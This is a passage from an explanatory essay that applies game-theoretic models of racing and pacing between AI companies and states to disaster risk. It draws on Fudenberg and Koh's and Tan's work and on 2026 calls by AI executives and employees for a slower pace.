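A greater hazard does shorten this race. If the hazard rose twice as fast, the firms would stop within five years, and the highest possible probability of disaster would fall from 63 to 39 percent. Tan considers a worse disaster, while this example considers a more likely one, but that difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms would also stop sooner if they lost more than their profits in a disaster.

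Their result depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems remained dangerous, a firm would compare its proportional gain with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is growing and r is the interest rate. In the example, this ratio falls from 40 percent at the start of the race to 13 percent after five years, when the hazard has reached 10 percent. Level firms gain 20 percent a year from progress, so stopping looks attractive at the start but not five years later. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm already in great danger as having "nothing left to lose", because it has less future profit to protect.

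### Slow news and doubts about the rival

If a firm's decision to stop takes time to become known, its rival takes its customers in the meantime, and the rival's progress continues to risk disaster. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. An information lag can therefore keep both firms in the race, while in the 1983 model it kept a follower in.

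Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard rate of 1 a year, so racing firms survive for a year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If each firm could immediately see the other stop, both would stop at once. Racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, and even then there are also equilibria in which the firms stop. In this example, a delay of a few months or years could prolong the race but not make it endless.

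When news travels faster, firms always stop eventually, but each tries to keep going until the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot becomes small when the news delay is short, under conditions that limit the hazard and ensure that a rival's progress hurts a firm.

Doubt about the rival can do more harm than delay does. Suppose each firm is either rational, and stops when stopping is in its interest, or never stops. The table uses the same figures and an average delay of two years.

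| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. Firms need little trust in this example because racing is so dangerous. A firm that races can expect profits worth little more than one year's income at the current rate, compared with ten years' income if both firms stop.

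When trust is low, faster news about a rival can make an agreement to stop fail. Suppose a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment, since waiting to check on the other would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting to check is safe enough to be tempting, so neither firm stops. If it takes less than seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

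### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, although an AI company can resume after a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety work advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of that maximum. There is a risk of disaster only while AI capabilities are ahead of safety, so the risk continues during a pause until safety catches up.

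Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. Whether firms will do this depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth they would give up. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, the outcomes are as follows:

| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
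| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

These results assume strategies that respond only to the firms' current positions. If the hazard grows as capabilities pull further ahead, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally costly.

The lower cutoff is the growth each firm loses if both slow down, and the upper cutoff is the growth a firm loses if it slows down while its rival races. If α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent a year. At a hazard of 10 percent and an interest rate of 12 percent, each firm is worth 14.3 years of current profits if both slow down and 8.3 if both race. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind without removing the danger.

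The outcome then depends on what each firm expects the other to do. They can keep pacing without a contract if each is ready to race as soon as the other speeds up. This threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by matching it. Greater patience and a higher hazard also help. But the cutoffs rise with the profits that firms make from progress, so a firm that expects very rapid growth holds back only if the hazard is higher.

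### Progress inside the laboratory

A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret until its new models become public. If that lag is L years, the firm can gain a lead of (1 − g)L years of full-speed progress before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead if both firms race after that. The table uses the same figures to show the longest lag at which pacing can last.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
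|---|---|
| 4% | None, since firms race even if progress is visible |
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 10% | 7.7 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Racing together also remains possible at every lag. Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. These lags apply when profits grow by tens of percent a year. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, and firms facing a hazard of 55 percent could sustain pacing only if rivals could see new capabilities within a month.

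Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the lag. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found, and Anthropic's redactions kept most of METR's best evidence from rivals.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Public statements from people at the companies fit the region in which both racing and pacing are possible. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked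 the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The essay compares capabilities and safety in much the same way as Fudenberg and Koh's model. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

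If the executives mean what they say, their companies are probably not in the region where only racing is possible, because firms there prefer racing together to pacing together. But the executives may also be thinking of harm to the public, which the model's firms ignore. Their personal preferences would then be weak evidence of whether racing or pacing together is more profitable for their companies.

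The speed of the response is also weak evidence that restraint spreads. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing a slower pace, but in the models, firms respond to a rival that has actually slowed down. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models in the following two months. Those releases don't prove that the companies ignored their own call, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and release dates reveal little about the pace of work inside a laboratory.

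An apparent lull in August is just as hard to interpret. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He said the companies had no formal agreement to slow down, though the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release. The companies may have been watching each other or waiting for the government, or they may have been between releases.

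Other evidence suggests that restraint has some effect on rivals, but not enough to rely on. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy a rival's unsafe shortcuts. People may therefore copy caution too, though the shortcuts in the experiment put nobody else at risk. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow down only modestly.

A better test would be whether a company slows down after reliable evidence that a rival has done so. This test needs measurements from inside the companies, which Amodei's proposals for legislation could provide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out five principles, which Mowshowitz lists as risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The evaluators could make a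 company's progress visible to others, and with an enforced speed limit, companies would not need to trust each other.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader.

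The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would not protect the leader in this way. A leader that starts level with safety holds its speed down while the follower races to catch up, and the two then advance together. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to slow down afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that did this against a rival that kept racing would end up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. A company's willingness to let rivals catch up would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than its support for a rule that slowed everyone equally.

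### More competitors

Tan's cancellation works for any number of players, because the disaster term is the same for all of them. But the harm each launch could cause grows with the number of players, so the liability that would make a leader wait grows too. With five players, the liability would be 5D instead of 2D.

Fudenberg and Koh's argument for an upper limit also extends to more firms. If each sees the others stop, one firm's decision can lead the next to stop, and so on until none is left. The limit itself moves, however. A firm with a small share of the market has more customers to win from its rivals, so its proportional gain from progress is greater. Extending the logit contest to several identical firms gives these results:

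| Firms | Latest date at which the race ends | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 63% |
| 3 | 13 years | 83% |
| 5 | 16 years | 92% |

Trust also becomes harder with more rivals, because it takes only one firm that won't stop for the danger to continue. If each rival has a 10 percent chance of never stopping, a firm with one rival faces a 10 percent chance of an endless race, while a firm with four rivals faces a 34 percent chance.

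In these calculations, only the most advanced firm creates danger. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if firms close behind it also add to the risk, each firm that stops might encourage the others to race for longer, because its exit makes the race a little safer for them.

Developers outside an agreement to slow down limit how much time it can gain. If the leading companies stopped, an open-weight developer three months behind would reach the frontier in three months if it kept its current pace. If the leaders slowed to half speed, catching up would take six. The agreement could last longer if outsiders depend on copying the leaders, since they would then slow down too.

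### States as competitors

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in both papers that their models may also describe competition between the United States and China. A government might be more cautious than a company because a disaster would kill its citizens as well as end companies' profits. But it might also see more to gain from winning if it expects advanced AI to bring military dominance. The balance between these two effects could put states in a different region from companies, even if both face the same hazard.

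Tan's remedies are harder to apply to states. A regulator can make a company deposit money before a launch, but no authority can readily do the same to a major power. A treaty to share the benefits would depend on the winner keeping its word. Pacing backed by the threat of a renewed race suits states better because it needs no court, but each side must be able to see the other's progress. Governments may hide military programmes for longer than companies hide new products, and may have less reason to believe a rival will stop.

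According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to concerns about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain its rival and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The measures he supports include the AI Overwatch bill, the Chip Security bill and a third bill. If such measures slow China's progress, American companies will have more time to pace their own work before China catches up. But the measures alone won't give China a reason to slow down once it has caught up.
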